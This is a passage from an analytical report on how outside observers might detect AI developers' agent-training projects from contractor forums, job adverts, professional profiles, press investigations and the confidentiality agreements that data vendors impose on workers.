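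Their sample leaves out anyone who doesn't post. One worker said that most high earners stay away from the forum because they are busy working. Others wanted no publicity because it would bring in more people to compete for the same tasks. If contractors on today's platforms behave similarly, forums may contain many posts about badly run projects and hardly any about well-paid ones that run smoothly.

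Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) probably offer the most useful method for an outside observer, in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*. They recorded the tasks available on Mechanical Turk over a period, then what workers on a forum thought of those tasks and the people who posted them. This let them compare complaints with the tasks, and they found missing instructions and tasks that nobody could complete. Nobody outside a vendor can do the same for an agent project, because the tasks are behind a login. The nearest public substitute for a task is the advert that recruited people to write it.

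### A codename for the codename

Contractors who fear being fired for breaking confidentiality often disguise a project's codename with another name on public forums. Dzieza gives the example of a project called "Raven", which becomes "Poe", after the poet who wrote "The Raven".

A codename seldom hints at the work. A South African contractor recounts in the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) that when Mindrift announced a project called "Elephant" on its Discord server, workers replied with elephant emojis to claim a place. Codenames help outsiders mainly by connecting posts. If ten people complain about a project called "Raven" over three months, a reader can work out roughly when it began, when the pay fell and when it paused, without learning who the client was. If five of them jokingly call it "Poe", a search for "Raven" will miss their posts. A reader can guess that the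 two names refer to the same project, but a wrong guess would merge two unrelated projects.

Moderators can remove posts. On a vendor's own Discord or Slack, the company's staff control what stays up and who may read it. A public forum is more open, but if its moderators work for the vendor, they have most reason to delete leaked details and complaints. If they do, an outsider who reads the forum a month later sees fewer of both than the contractors did. Saving a daily copy of the forum would catch some deletions, though a missing post proves little by itself, since people also delete their own posts when they worry that they have said too much.

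### What an advert has to reveal

Job adverts are harder to keep vague than forum posts, because a vendor has to give applicants some idea of the field, the skills required and the pay. An advert for pharmacists has to mention pharmacy, and software engineers will want to know which languages and programs they'll be using.

Job adverts are plentiful. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open jobs from the job boards of 60 platforms on December 5, 2026. One of its twelve categories was "Agentic & RL Envs" (RL is reinforcement learning). The site earns commission on some sign-ups and offers to find experts for AI companies, so it benefits from a long list. Some of the listings on its front page were more than a year old.

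The four adverts below show how much the details vary. They are Surge AI's *Senior Software Engineer*, Mindrift's *Freelance Agent Evaluation Engineer* (2026), an advert for agent evaluators on the freelancing site Freelancer, and *Architecture Expert* on Job Bank, a Canadian government website.

| Advert | Work | Background wanted | Hourly pay | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Build coding environments, tests and rubrics | Experience of shipping large software systems | $100–150 or more | Training and evaluating coding agents |
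| Mindrift | Build a virtual company with code, tickets and conversations, then write tasks in it | Five years of software development; six or more named programs | Up to $40 | Evaluating coding agents |
| Freelancer | Design long tasks, run two models, review their trajectories | AI evaluation, Python and its testing software | Bids averaged $10 | Benchmarking agents and shaping their training |
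| Job Bank | Write tasks and rubrics about architectural documents | Architecture | $50 | Evaluating AI models |

An outsider could learn from Surge's advert alone that developers pay for agent training. Surge tells applicants that "frontier labs train on the agentic coding RL environments you create." The advert doesn't name the labs or give the number of environments. The architecture advert isn't evidence of agent training, because reading floor plans is also a useful skill for a chatbot.

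Mindrift's advert mentions only evaluation. That shouldn't reassure an enforcer much, since the same simulated company could be used for training. Under a tools-only rule, a developer with something to hide would also have an obvious reason to write "evaluation". It would be harder for the developer to disguise that it wants a virtual company with a believable history, because applicants have to know how to build one.

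The Freelancer advert is close to a full task specification. Each task must make the agent coordinate several tools, keep track of information between steps and produce a result that can be checked. The contractor runs the task on two models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and compares the trajectories. The rubric's criteria are weighted from −5 to +5, with at least one negative weight, and a program checks the final state of the system. Contractors also label safety failures by type and by the step at which they occurred. They then take the better trajectory and work with the model until it passes every criterion. The advert calls the result a "silver trajectory". A benchmark might use this to prove that the task is possible, but a polished record of every step is more obviously useful to someone who wants another model to copy it.

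Who placed the advert is much less clear. It could have been a vendor, a subcontractor reselling part of a larger order, or someone with a private project. The bids averaged about a tenth of what Surge offers engineers, which would fit a subcontractor, but freelancers on open marketplaces often bid low.

### Developers' own adverts

Developers also recruit employees, and these adverts name the company. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers the roles open at several leading developers in early March 2026. Anthropic was hiring for an Environment Scaling team, which builds training environments and manages the vendors that supply them, and for a Universes team, which builds very realistic settings for training agents on long tasks. An OpenAI advert for researchers describes a team that builds the environments and graders for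 the company's next agents, and lists "long-horizon execution" among the abilities the team works on.

These adverts are better evidence of agent training than anything on a worker forum, and nobody had to breach an agreement to supply them. They are also the easiest evidence to change. OpenAI and Anthropic describe this work openly because it is lawful and attracts researchers. If a rule forbade the work, they would presumably stop describing it, but a vendor would still need to specify the profession and the software in its adverts.

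Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open human-data roles at xAI, which suggests that the company prefers to label data in-house. They found no dedicated roles for human labelers at the other developers. An observer who watched only the vendors would miss much of the data work at a developer that used its own staff. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that the number of adverts is a poor guide to the number of people hired, because one listing can lead to ten hires or none.

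Larger collections of adverts exist, but researchers may filter out annotation and expert contract jobs. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, built a classifier to find AI development jobs in US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. It counted roles that require specialized skills and contribute directly to the technical development of AI. A nurse who writes rubrics would probably fall outside this definition, because a vendor hires her for her nursing knowledge.

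### CVs and professional profiles

Describing past projects helps contractors get new ones. Sovrano AI, for example, gives incomplete profiles lower priority when it hires people to grade coding agents. But confidentiality terms limit what contractors can say. Under one Mercor agreement that Dzieza describes, they may say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab improve its models.

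A profile that followed this wording would typically show a profession, a vendor, a start date and a title such as "AI trainer". One profile reveals almost nothing about the client's purpose, but two hundred could reveal more. If many tax accountants joined the same vendor in the same month, the vendor was probably recruiting for a large tax project, and a reader could then look for adverts that explain what the accountants were making. Counting profiles also avoids putting any one person at risk of dismissal.

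Some people disclose more when they apply for work in public. Anyone can read the bids under the Freelancer advert, where applicants mention experience with rubrics, multi-step tasks and agent trajectories, and at least one names earlier vendors. But much of this vocabulary comes straight from the advert, so using it is weak evidence that an applicant has ever seen a trajectory. Some bids may also be machine-written, since one consisted entirely of an error message from software that had failed to reach a language model.

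People also give false answers about themselves for other reasons. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers, and nearly half said they had lied on demographic questions. This is a reason to rely on patterns across many profiles, although lying about demographics is different from inventing a job, and professional profiles carry a real name that colleagues can check.

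### Following adverts over time

The most thorough attempt to follow a vendor's adverts is the Pulitzer Center investigation by the journalists Kathryn Cleary and Marché Arends. They began with screenshots of Mindrift's job posts on LinkedIn, then tried a program that copied the posts automatically, but LinkedIn sent them warnings. They then noticed that the "apply" button led to Workable, a recruitment website where each advert had its own ID number and separate fields for title, location and requirements. They collected the adverts from Workable every day and analyzed those from March 16 to July 19, 2025.

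In that time Mindrift posted more than 5,770 adverts across 62 countries. GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* explains how the two journalists grouped them. They first merged similar titles by hand, but this involved too much interpretation. Grouping the adverts by identical text worked better. The 5,770 adverts had only 238 different titles and 144 distinct combinations of requirements and description, or about 40 adverts for each underlying job. Mindrift also kept removing adverts and posting them again with little or no change. Counting each advert as a separate job would therefore have greatly overstated the variety of the work.

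Copies on other websites make this worse. The text of Mindrift's 2026 advert also appears on hackajob. The vendor OpenTrain has posted one job under two titles with the same listing number, and the advert's wording closely resembles micro1's advert for an *AI Evaluation Specialist*. The two vendors may have been filling the same client's order, or one may have copied the other's advert.

Once duplicates are removed, changes in the text of adverts can suggest how the work is changing. Mindrift's *Agent Evaluation Engineer* (2025), posted that November, described work writing test cases, defining the correct behavior and analyzing agents' logs. By the following May, the company wanted people to build an entire virtual firm and invent tasks inside it. This looks like a move toward longer and more realistic tasks, but two adverts can't establish a trend, and Mindrift may have been running both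 kinds of project all along. An undated copy on the careers site Teal has the later advert's title but duties much like the earlier one's, so an observer who tracked only titles would have confused the two kinds of work.

Observers who check infrequently can also miss adverts. Half the adverts for robotics data come down within 7.6 days, according to figures that AITraining.jobs gives beside micro1's *AI Video Evaluator* advert. Someone who checked every four weeks would have at most a 27% chance of seeing any one of those short-lived adverts (7.6 ÷ 28). Adverts for agent work may stay up for more or less time.

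A bigger problem is that an advert doesn't prove any work exists. Mindrift says on its website that if a company asks for 50 cybersecurity experts, Mindrift will already have found and vetted them. One Nigerian contractor spent nearly three months on its tests and another month waiting for her first task. So a burst of adverts for cybersecurity experts might mean that a client has placed an order, that Mindrift hopes one will, or that Mindrift wants to look large. Antonio Casilli, a professor who studies data work, thinks the adverts are aimed partly at investors.

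Recruiters and referrers also make online posts less reliable as evidence. Katya first came across Mercor through a LinkedIn post by another firm, Crossing Hurdles. The post offered copywriting from $45 an hour and led to an interview with an AI called Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the tab, but the job was real. Mindrift pays its workers a fee when someone they refer completes tasks, so an enthusiastic post about a new project may come from someone who has never worked on it.

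Forum posts can help here by showing whether people who answered the adverts got any work. Suppose a vendor starts advertising in April for hospital pharmacists who know a particular dispensing program. In June, several people on a forum complain that a pharmacy project has paused, and in August the vendor advertises only for cancer pharmacists. The adverts name the profession and the software, and the complaints show that the project had been active. A reader could reasonably conclude that somebody had ordered pharmacy data and then narrowed the order, perhaps after trying the data on a model. If the adverts also mentioned a simulated hospital and agent trajectories, the project was probably agent work.

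A covert project might leave fewer traces than this invented one. A vendor with a large pool of vetted experts could invite the pharmacists privately, without posting an advert. Handshake, which has its own network of students and graduates, would be well placed to do this.

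## What have journalists and researchers learned from workers?

Adverts and forum posts reveal some details by accident. Some contractors also deliberately describe their work to reporters, unions and academics, who can ask follow-up questions, look at documents and ask the company about the claims. These accounts differ a lot in how much the interviewer could check, and most are not about agents.

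### Sama's work for OpenAI

In January 2023, *TIME* published *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), one of the first detailed accounts of the people behind ChatGPT. It reported that OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing company, in November 2021. About three dozen workers in Kenya labeled the passages, which described sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of the workers, who remained anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods, and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips.

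The documents settled most questions about money. OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, at a rate of $12.50 an hour, while workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The workload remained in dispute, as three employees said managers expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the target was 70.

The two sides also disagreed about why the work stopped. Sama said it canceled the project because OpenAI had asked for illegal images. Four employees said their managers blamed an article that *TIME* had just published about Sama's work for Facebook. Perrigo obtained a Slack message that Sama's chief executive sent three days after that article appeared, telling colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The timing fits the employees' version but doesn't rule out the company's.

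OpenAI confirmed that the text labels went into a tool for detecting toxic content, which the company later built into ChatGPT. A worker who spent all day sorting passages by type of abuse could probably have guessed that the labels were for a filter. Guessing the product would have been much harder, because Sama delivered its last batch in March 2022 and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until that November.

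In February 2022 Sama collected a trial batch of 1,400 images for OpenAI. Perrigo saw a billing document that listed the price, $787.50, and OpenAI's codes for the image categories, but he couldn't establish what the images were for. OpenAI said only that labeling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer. It also makes image generators, so a reasonable guess is that the images were for a filter for one of those.

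In CJR's interview *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), the reporter explained that he was already covering the vendor, Sama, and learned that OpenAI was a client only after his Facebook investigation came out. He pointed out that Sama was the only outsourcer known to have done this work for ChatGPT. Other outsourcers may have gone unnoticed because no reporter was already investigating them. An enforcer who relied on the press would have heard about the project only ten months after the last delivery.

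Later in 2023 Dzieza, who later wrote the 2026 feature about Mercor, talked to dozens of annotators, none of whom would let him use their real names. He said in NPR's *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans* that the job gives annotators a "ground-level view" of what companies are working on and of some of their training methods. Companies want to keep this private, but they need so many people that leaks are hard to police. He also tried the work himself, labeling clothes in photographs and traffic cones for self-driving cars.

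How much annotators could tell about the purpose of their work depended on the task. Anyone who labels traffic cones for self-driving cars has a fair idea of what the labels are for. Victor, an annotator in Nairobi, once stayed up for 36 hours labeling elbows and knees in photographs without knowing why anyone wanted this done.

### Project Mercury

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported on a project, codenamed Mercury, that was closer to agent work. According to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025), more than 100 former investment bankers were helping OpenAI teach its AI to build financial models, the spreadsheets that banks use to analyze a merger or a share sale.

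The report is based on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the project. The documents contained the codename and the participants' backgrounds. Some participants had worked at Goldman Sachs, Evercore or KKR, and others were still studying for MBAs at Harvard or MIT. The unnamed person supplied nearly all the details about the work. Participants earned $150 an hour and submitted one financial model a week. They wrote a request in simple terms, built the spreadsheet that answered it, and corrected it after a reviewer's comments. The corrected spreadsheet then went into OpenAI's systems.

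A request paired with an expert's finished spreadsheet is a golden output, which could be used for a chatbot, an agent or a test. El Chmouri doesn't mention a simulated office, an automatic check or a record of the steps. Participants had to follow the industry's formatting rules, including margin sizes and italics for percentages. That suggests OpenAI wanted files a bank could use without tidying them up, but a bank could want such files from a tool as well as an agent.

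OpenAI replied that it works with experts "to improve and evaluate the capability of our models", which covers both training and testing. It added that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay the experts. According to the article, the AI is intended to replace entry-level tasks at investment banks, but OpenAI didn't say that in its statement.

At a quota of one spreadsheet a week, 100 bankers would give OpenAI 2,000 spreadsheets in twenty weeks, about as many examples as Mercor used in its latest experiment on training agents. This estimate relies on one person's description of the quota, and the comparison is inexact because Mercor's tasks also came with a simulated office.

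### Project Lily

The best-documented recent case concerns a chatbot. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the technology site 404 Media, that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT users' conversations for OpenAI. He had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and several of the users' prompts, and he interviewed someone who works with them.

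Contractors choose a task from a dashboard and read a user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's past requests to ChatGPT. They write down what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's answers. According to one guide, an excellent answer is helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Other material covers teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person.

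OpenAI mainly addressed privacy in its response. It said that software removes personal information before a conversation reaches the contractors, but acknowledged that some sensitive details get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

The guides, the rating system and examples of the tasks are all available, and they leave little doubt that Project Lily was chatbot tuning. An enforcer who obtained the same material could usefully rule out this project as a concern, but would learn little about the several other projects OpenAI had at the time.

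Cox quoted none of the prompts to protect his source, because OpenAI could presumably look up which contractors had received a particular conversation. As a result, other people can't check his reading of the prompts against the originals.

Eight days later he published a second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which drew on new internal documents and three contractors from various OpenAI projects. In both articles, he invited reviewers to contact him on the messaging app Signal from a device they didn't use for work, so the first may have helped produce sources for the second. According to one of the new documents, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

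The second article is about three contractors whom vendors had dismissed for using AI, and it shows how well a reporter can establish a workplace rule. All three said that people who review other contractors' work must not use AI to do it, and a document contained the same rule. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, confirmed that its contracts forbid contractors to use language models on projects. One contractor also shared a letter that Cox described only as "presented as" a termination letter, since such letters are easy to forge.

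### Recordings of people at work

Several reports from late 2026 describe companies recording people as they do their jobs, mostly physical work. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) describes factory workers in India who wear GoPro cameras so that robots can eventually learn their jobs. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) covers Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical tasks from their own point of view. The company says its customers include three frontier AI labs.

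People who film their own hands for a robotics project know more about its purpose than Victor did with his elbows and knees. They still can't tell whether the robot will repeat one motion on a production line, which is closer to a tool, or plan its own work, as an agent would. A customer's reputation as a chatbot company doesn't settle the question either, because the same lab may be working on both.

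The clearest report about recording computer work is about employees. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Verge*. Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers. Its chief technology officer wrote in a memo that he was working toward a company where "our agents primarily do the work". Staff couldn't opt out on their work laptops, and a petition about it eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures.

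Meta's management told employees the purpose of the recordings, but accounts conflict on whether the recordings ever trained a model. A developer that had to hide such a project could leave out the memo, but the recording software would still be running on its employees' laptops, so they could also be witnesses.

Detailed accounts from contractors who build environments are rarer. Dzieza's 2026 feature, which describes world-building projects, is still among the best examples. He interviewed more than 30 workers across the data business, most of whom wanted pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. He also quoted Mercor's training materials, spoke to a senior employee of another data company and included a reply from Mercor's spokesperson. The instruction to "role-play a real-life team" comes from the training materials, and a worker described the several 16-hour days.

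### Surveys and workers who gave their names

Unions and nonprofits can reach more workers than most reporters do. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report produced by the union's Alphabet Workers Union and the nonprofit TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 in-depth interviews. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

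Few of the workers surveyed are likely to have built simulated offices. Mercor says its experts earn on average more than five times the survey's median wage, and one of the workers the Communications Workers of America quotes by name rates search quality for Google. The survey may also overrepresent people with complaints, since they have more reason to answer a union's questions.

The finding closest to training aims is that some 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. This doesn't reveal much about agents, because a tool that drafts letters can put a secretary out of work without being an agent, and respondents may have formed their opinion from the news instead of their tasks.

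Some workers speak under their own names, especially journalists who have taken up data work. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) draws on interviews with several of them about Scale AI's Outlier platform, dozens of public adverts seeking journalists, and a reply from Scale AI. The journalists mostly checked facts in chatbots' answers. One of them, Eliza Partika, might check that a cover letter used the right experience and tone, or that an explanation of Hamlet's soliloquy was sound.

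The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* is based on interviews with four freelance journalists in Canada, India, Germany and the United States. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI correcting transcriptions and tracing how its chatbot, Grok, arrived at false claims. Bisma Farooq anonymized images and checked Urdu for Invisible. Darius Osborne reviewed AI-generated videos for Meta. None of them described training an agent.

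Bettina Blass, the German journalist, knew far more about her project's purpose than most contractors do. A start-up called tisix.io recruited her to write rules for a program that turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. She could name the product and explain what each rule was for, and her description makes clear that it was a tool. She worked directly with the company building it, so no vendor was involved who could withhold its purpose.

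Mercor's contractors also sometimes give their names. Futurism relays a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. Contractors who speak openly tend to describe ordinary work like hers, perhaps because those on more sensitive projects are more cautious, or because most data work is ordinary.

### What testimony established without documents

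In February 2025, Partika said publicly, under her own name, that she reviewed real, anonymized chat histories from products like Meta AI and ChatGPT. Cox documented this practice at OpenAI nineteen months later. The leaked Project Lily material added the exact instructions, the summaries of users' earlier chats and the project's name, and it gave Cox something specific to ask OpenAI about.

Testimony was also enough to establish how the work was done day to day. Bloomberg's source could describe the order in which a banker wrote a request, built a spreadsheet and fixed it, even though the documents mostly identified the participants. Workers are less reliable on numbers and on anything that happens after they hand in their work. Without the contracts, the four Sama employees couldn't have established what OpenAI paid Sama. Bloomberg's source said the spreadsheets went into OpenAI's systems,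 but it isn't clear how that person knew.

Instruction guides and views of the interface are much more useful for identifying agent training than payslips and contracts. They show what the model has to do, and therefore whether it is being trained as an agent or a chatbot, while payslips and contracts prove that a project existed and who paid for it. Of the three OpenAI investigations, only the one into Project Lily had plenty of guides or interface views.

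Contractors often lose access to such documents just when they have the most reason to talk. When companies dropped Fowler, the screenwriter excerpted by Longreads, the Slack channel disappeared and she lost access to the shared documents. A reporter who finds a former contractor may therefore get a good description of a task but no copy of its instructions. Documents also come from breaches of vendors' systems, which don't require any worker to come forward.

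The companies' replies to reporters have been surprisingly helpful. OpenAI answered questions about Sama, Mercury and Lily, and each answer supported the basic story that it was using outside workers to improve its models. It could answer with little risk because the work was lawful. A developer running a forbidden project would have strong reason to deny it or say nothing, so reporters would probably not get this kind of confirmation.

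### How much of this concerns agents?

The table compares the main accounts, including the reporting on Project Stagecraft. These accounts aren't a random sample of data work, so they can't show what share of that work goes into training agents.

| Account | People interviewed | Documents or other checks | Work described | Evidence of training for general agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, 2023 | 4 | Contracts, payslips, messages | Labeling toxic text | None |
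| Annotators, 2023 | Dozens | Reporter tried the work | Images, driving data, chatbots | None |
| Outlier, 2025 | Several, by name | Public adverts | Checking chatbot answers | None |
| Project Mercury, 2025 | 1 | Internal documents | Financial models | Unclear |
| World-building, 2026 | Some of more than 30 | Mercor's training materials | Simulated offices | Strong |
| Project Stagecraft, 2026 | Several | Dozens of pages of project documents | Professional assignments | Unclear |
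| Project Lily, 2026 | 1 | Guides, Slack channels, prompts | Rating chatbot answers | None |
| US survey | 160, plus 15 interviews | Not applicable | Mixed data work | None |

Only the world-building accounts clearly describe work on an agent. This is partly because much of the older testimony comes from people who were helping to build chatbots. Reporters and unions also tend to ask about other things, even when the workers they talk to might know something about agents.

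Pay is an obvious subject because workers know what they earn and can often prove it. They can notice that their rate has fallen without knowing the purpose of a project. In August 2023 *The Washington Post* interviewed 36 current and former Scale AI freelancers in the Philippines, as CJR recounts, and found that payments were routinely late or never came. Workers can corroborate each other's accounts of late payments, but if they agree about a project's purpose, they might only be repeating the same guess.

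Workers who approach a reporter also usually have a grievance. Perrigo told CJR that some of his sources had so little to lose that they felt they had no option but to speak. A well-paid consultant who enjoys work such as inventing a mining company has less reason to risk speaking, although she may know far more about how a developer trains its agents.

The law also encourages questions about labor. In the six months before Dzieza's feature appeared in March 2026, workers filed three class actions against Mercor, all accusing it of wrongly classifying them as independent contractors. A reporter who finds evidence of underpayment may therefore have found a breach of the law, whereas vendors advertise simulated law firms on their websites. Unions focus even more narrowly on labor, since their job is to improve pay and conditions.

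Readers' interests also shape the coverage. Project Lily was a story about privacy partly because ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, any of whom might wonder who has read their chats. Readers are also interested in job losses. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Lora Kelley's article in the Star, begins by reporting that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day to help make their own jobs obsolete. Bianet likewise focuses on who the expert contractors are, including laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who can't find work.

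Some reporters want to explain the training itself. *The invisible labor of AI*, the Online Journalism Awards entry for two of Dzieza's stories about Mercor, praises them for showing how AI works "on a very mechanical level" and also presents them as stories about the harm AI does to people. The world-building passage takes up only a few paragraphs of a long article mostly about unstable work, falling pay and surveillance.

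A lack of press reports about agent training is therefore weak evidence that a developer isn't doing any. A tools-only rule might change what reporters look for, because a hidden agent project would then be a scandal in itself. In the interviews they already do, reporters could learn a good deal by also asking which programs the model could operate, whether the files returned to their original state after each attempt, and whether anyone had to judge the model's steps.

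## What do nondisclosure agreements prevent?

Before they see any work, contractors usually accept a confidentiality agreement that bars them from telling a reporter details such as whether the files reset or whether anyone graded the model's steps. Few of these agreements are public, but the full text of the *Contributor Services Agreement* used by TELUS Digital, a large Canadian outsourcing company, is online.

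### What the contracts forbid

TELUS Digital treats as confidential any non-public information that it or its customers give a contractor. The definition lists rating rules, guidelines and training documents. It also includes whatever the contractor produces, so a contractor who writes a rubric can't show it to anyone. Contractors also can't disclose "any information about the Services" or the customer's identity in any materials, including social media posts. If the company asks, they must return or destroy their copies and certify in writing that they have done so. These duties continue indefinitely after the contract ends.

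The contract exempts information that is already public or that the contractor rightfully got elsewhere. It is less clear about conclusions that contractors reach on their own. A contractor might notice that a mailbox returns to its original state every night and conclude that the client is training an agent. Nobody gave the contractor that conclusion, so it arguably isn't confidential information, but it would be hard to explain without describing the mailbox. At Outlier, Scale AI's platform, "it's strictly forbidden to discuss our suspicions" about clients, a language specialist there said in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*.

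The Mercor agreement that Dzieza describes is stricter than the company's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies*. The agreement limits contractors to phrases like "providing expertise in XYZ domain" and bars those who learn the client's identity from telling even their colleagues. The policies let contractors name Mercor on LinkedIn, review it on Glassdoor and summarize their work at a high level. One approved example describes writing coding problems that models couldn't solve (stumpers) and then documenting the correct solutions (golden outputs), so contractors can reveal a little about how Mercor's clients train their models. The policies still prohibit naming clients, describing client-specific work, posting screenshots and repeating questions that other contractors asked.

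None of Mercor's approved examples concerns agents. A contractor could probably write "designed tasks for AI agents" on a profile without breaking the policy. That would confirm that someone is training or testing agents but would not indicate who.

Hardly anyone has compared confidentiality terms across vendors. SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies, identified at least 30 firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but it worked from public sources and didn't compare the firms' confidentiality terms. It did find that Amazon checks whether a vendor's employees sign nondisclosure agreements before recommending the vendor in its cloud marketplace, and there is no indication that Amazon checks their working conditions (Silva, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*).

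The nearest thing to a comparison is RBUS's *Read Before You Sign*, an anonymous website whose makers reviewed dozens of AI contractors' agreements. It describes some that make their own terms secret, so a contractor can't ask other people whether to sign, and others that let the company monitor a contractor's personal computer without notice. The website doesn't give the number of contracts with each clause or name the platforms that use them, so it is more useful as a list of clauses to look for than as evidence of how common they are.

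According to Dias's *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026), Appen, another vendor, tells workers not to discuss confidential information in groups or chats outside its own channels. Claru's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* lets the customer demand a contractor's business records until a year after the last project, to check that the contractor kept information confidential.

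Contractors can rarely negotiate their contracts. Laura Kittel, an academic looking for work, tried to amend hers with Mercor because she thought it gave away rights to her future papers. Mercor's AI assistant, Melvin, replied by email that the contract couldn't be amended, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* article.

### Why companies want secrecy

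Clients have a good commercial reason for these terms, because an order for training data shows what a developer thinks its model is bad at and plans to improve. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google quickly said it would stop using Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning its strategy and priorities. Silva cites reports that Google had provided about $150 million of Scale's revenue, or around a fifth. Google would be unlikely to replace such a large supplier unless it thought its orders revealed a lot.

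OpenAI seems to have the same worry about people who work for its rivals. Under OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, a subcontractor's staff must accept written confidentiality obligations and may not provide similar services to another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI approves. The document doesn't mention data vendors, so these exact terms may not apply to them.

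Secrecy also protects the data. If the answers to a set of test tasks appear online, a model can memorize them, and the test no longer measures whether it can do the job. Some contractors see private material too, such as the ChatGPT conversations in Project Lily.

Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that secrecy also benefits developers by keeping workers from using their experience to ask for more money. He said the silence is "like their pricing power". Someone who has spent six months building simulated law firms can't show any of that work to the next vendor, which can then pay them as a beginner. This gives companies a motive to write agreements that cover far more than their trade secrets.

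### How companies enforce the agreements

The simplest penalty is to stop giving a contractor work. On Data Annotation Tech, Surge AI's platform, contractors often learn they have lost their job when they log in and see an empty dashboard. They call this "the dash of death". One man who taught voice models to respond with the right amount of feeling found that the support button no longer worked either.

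Contractors are probably more careful when they aren't told why people lose work. If a contractor posts about a project on Monday and has no tasks on Thursday, everyone who saw the post may assume it was the cause, even if the project had ended. Dismissals for disclosure are hard to find. The contractors in Dzieza's feature mostly lost work because they were slow, because a project stopped, or for no stated reason. The closest case Silva mentions is at GlobalLogic, which reportedly fired people working on Google's Gemini models after they raised concerns about pay and conditions.

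Vendors can also withhold pay. Under the *Contractor Terms of Use* of HumanSignal, which runs an annotation platform for other companies, a contractor who shares the content of a task may lose both their account and the payment for that task. Mercor's *Worker Terms of Service* formerly prohibited contractors from working for two years for any company that Mercor had introduced them to, directly or indirectly, without Mercor's consent. A contractor who knew the customer only as "the client" couldn't have known which employers this covered. California law voids most such restrictions.

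The vendors also run most of the places where contractors talk to each other. When Mercor moved thousands of people from its video-tagging project to the lower-paid version, the new Slack workspace had only two channels, and direct messages no longer worked. Mercor may have done this to save on support, but it also meant contractors could not talk privately there.

#### Monitoring software

Katya had to install monitoring software before she could start at Mercor. Chris, who used to write for reality television, worked with a program called Insightful running, which timed his work to the second and recorded everything he did on his computer. If he didn't type for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working. Outlier uses a timer from Hubstaff.

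Vendors say they need this software to count hours and catch people who use AI. It would also discourage a contractor from copying the instructions into a private file or visiting a forum during paid hours. It can't do much against a determined leaker, who could photograph the screen with a phone. Contractors also turn it off. Chris did so to look faster by reading instructions unpaid, and the retail specialist who was writing stumpers did so before asking a chatbot for help.

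Monitoring can itself expose secrets, because a screenshot taken during a task copies the material that the confidentiality agreement was supposed to protect. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions over a breach at one of Mercor's partners. According to the suits, the exposed material included screenshots from contractors' computers. teiss' *Mercor faces class action lawsuits after data breach exposes contractor information* reports that the plaintiffs also claim Mercor shared monitoring data with its clients.

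#### The threat of a lawsuit

Under TELUS Digital's contract, a lawsuit could be very expensive for a contractor. Contractors agree that any breach would cause "irreparable harm" and that the company may seek an immediate court order. If they break the agreement, they must also cover the company's losses and legal fees. TELUS Digital caps its own liability at three months of the contractor's fees but sets no such cap on the contractor's. Its customers may enforce the terms directly, so a contractor might have to deal with a customer's lawyers as well.

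There is no publicly known case of a vendor or developer suing a contractor for describing a project. The closest is Scale AI's September 2025 suit against Mercor and Eugene Ling, an executive who had left Scale to join Mercor. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports the allegation that Ling copied over a hundred confidential files, some about strategy for a major customer, and gave them to Mercor. The suit also claims breach of contract, according to Combs (2025), in *Scale AI versus Mercor*. Giving strategy documents to a competitor is very different from telling a journalist about a rubric.

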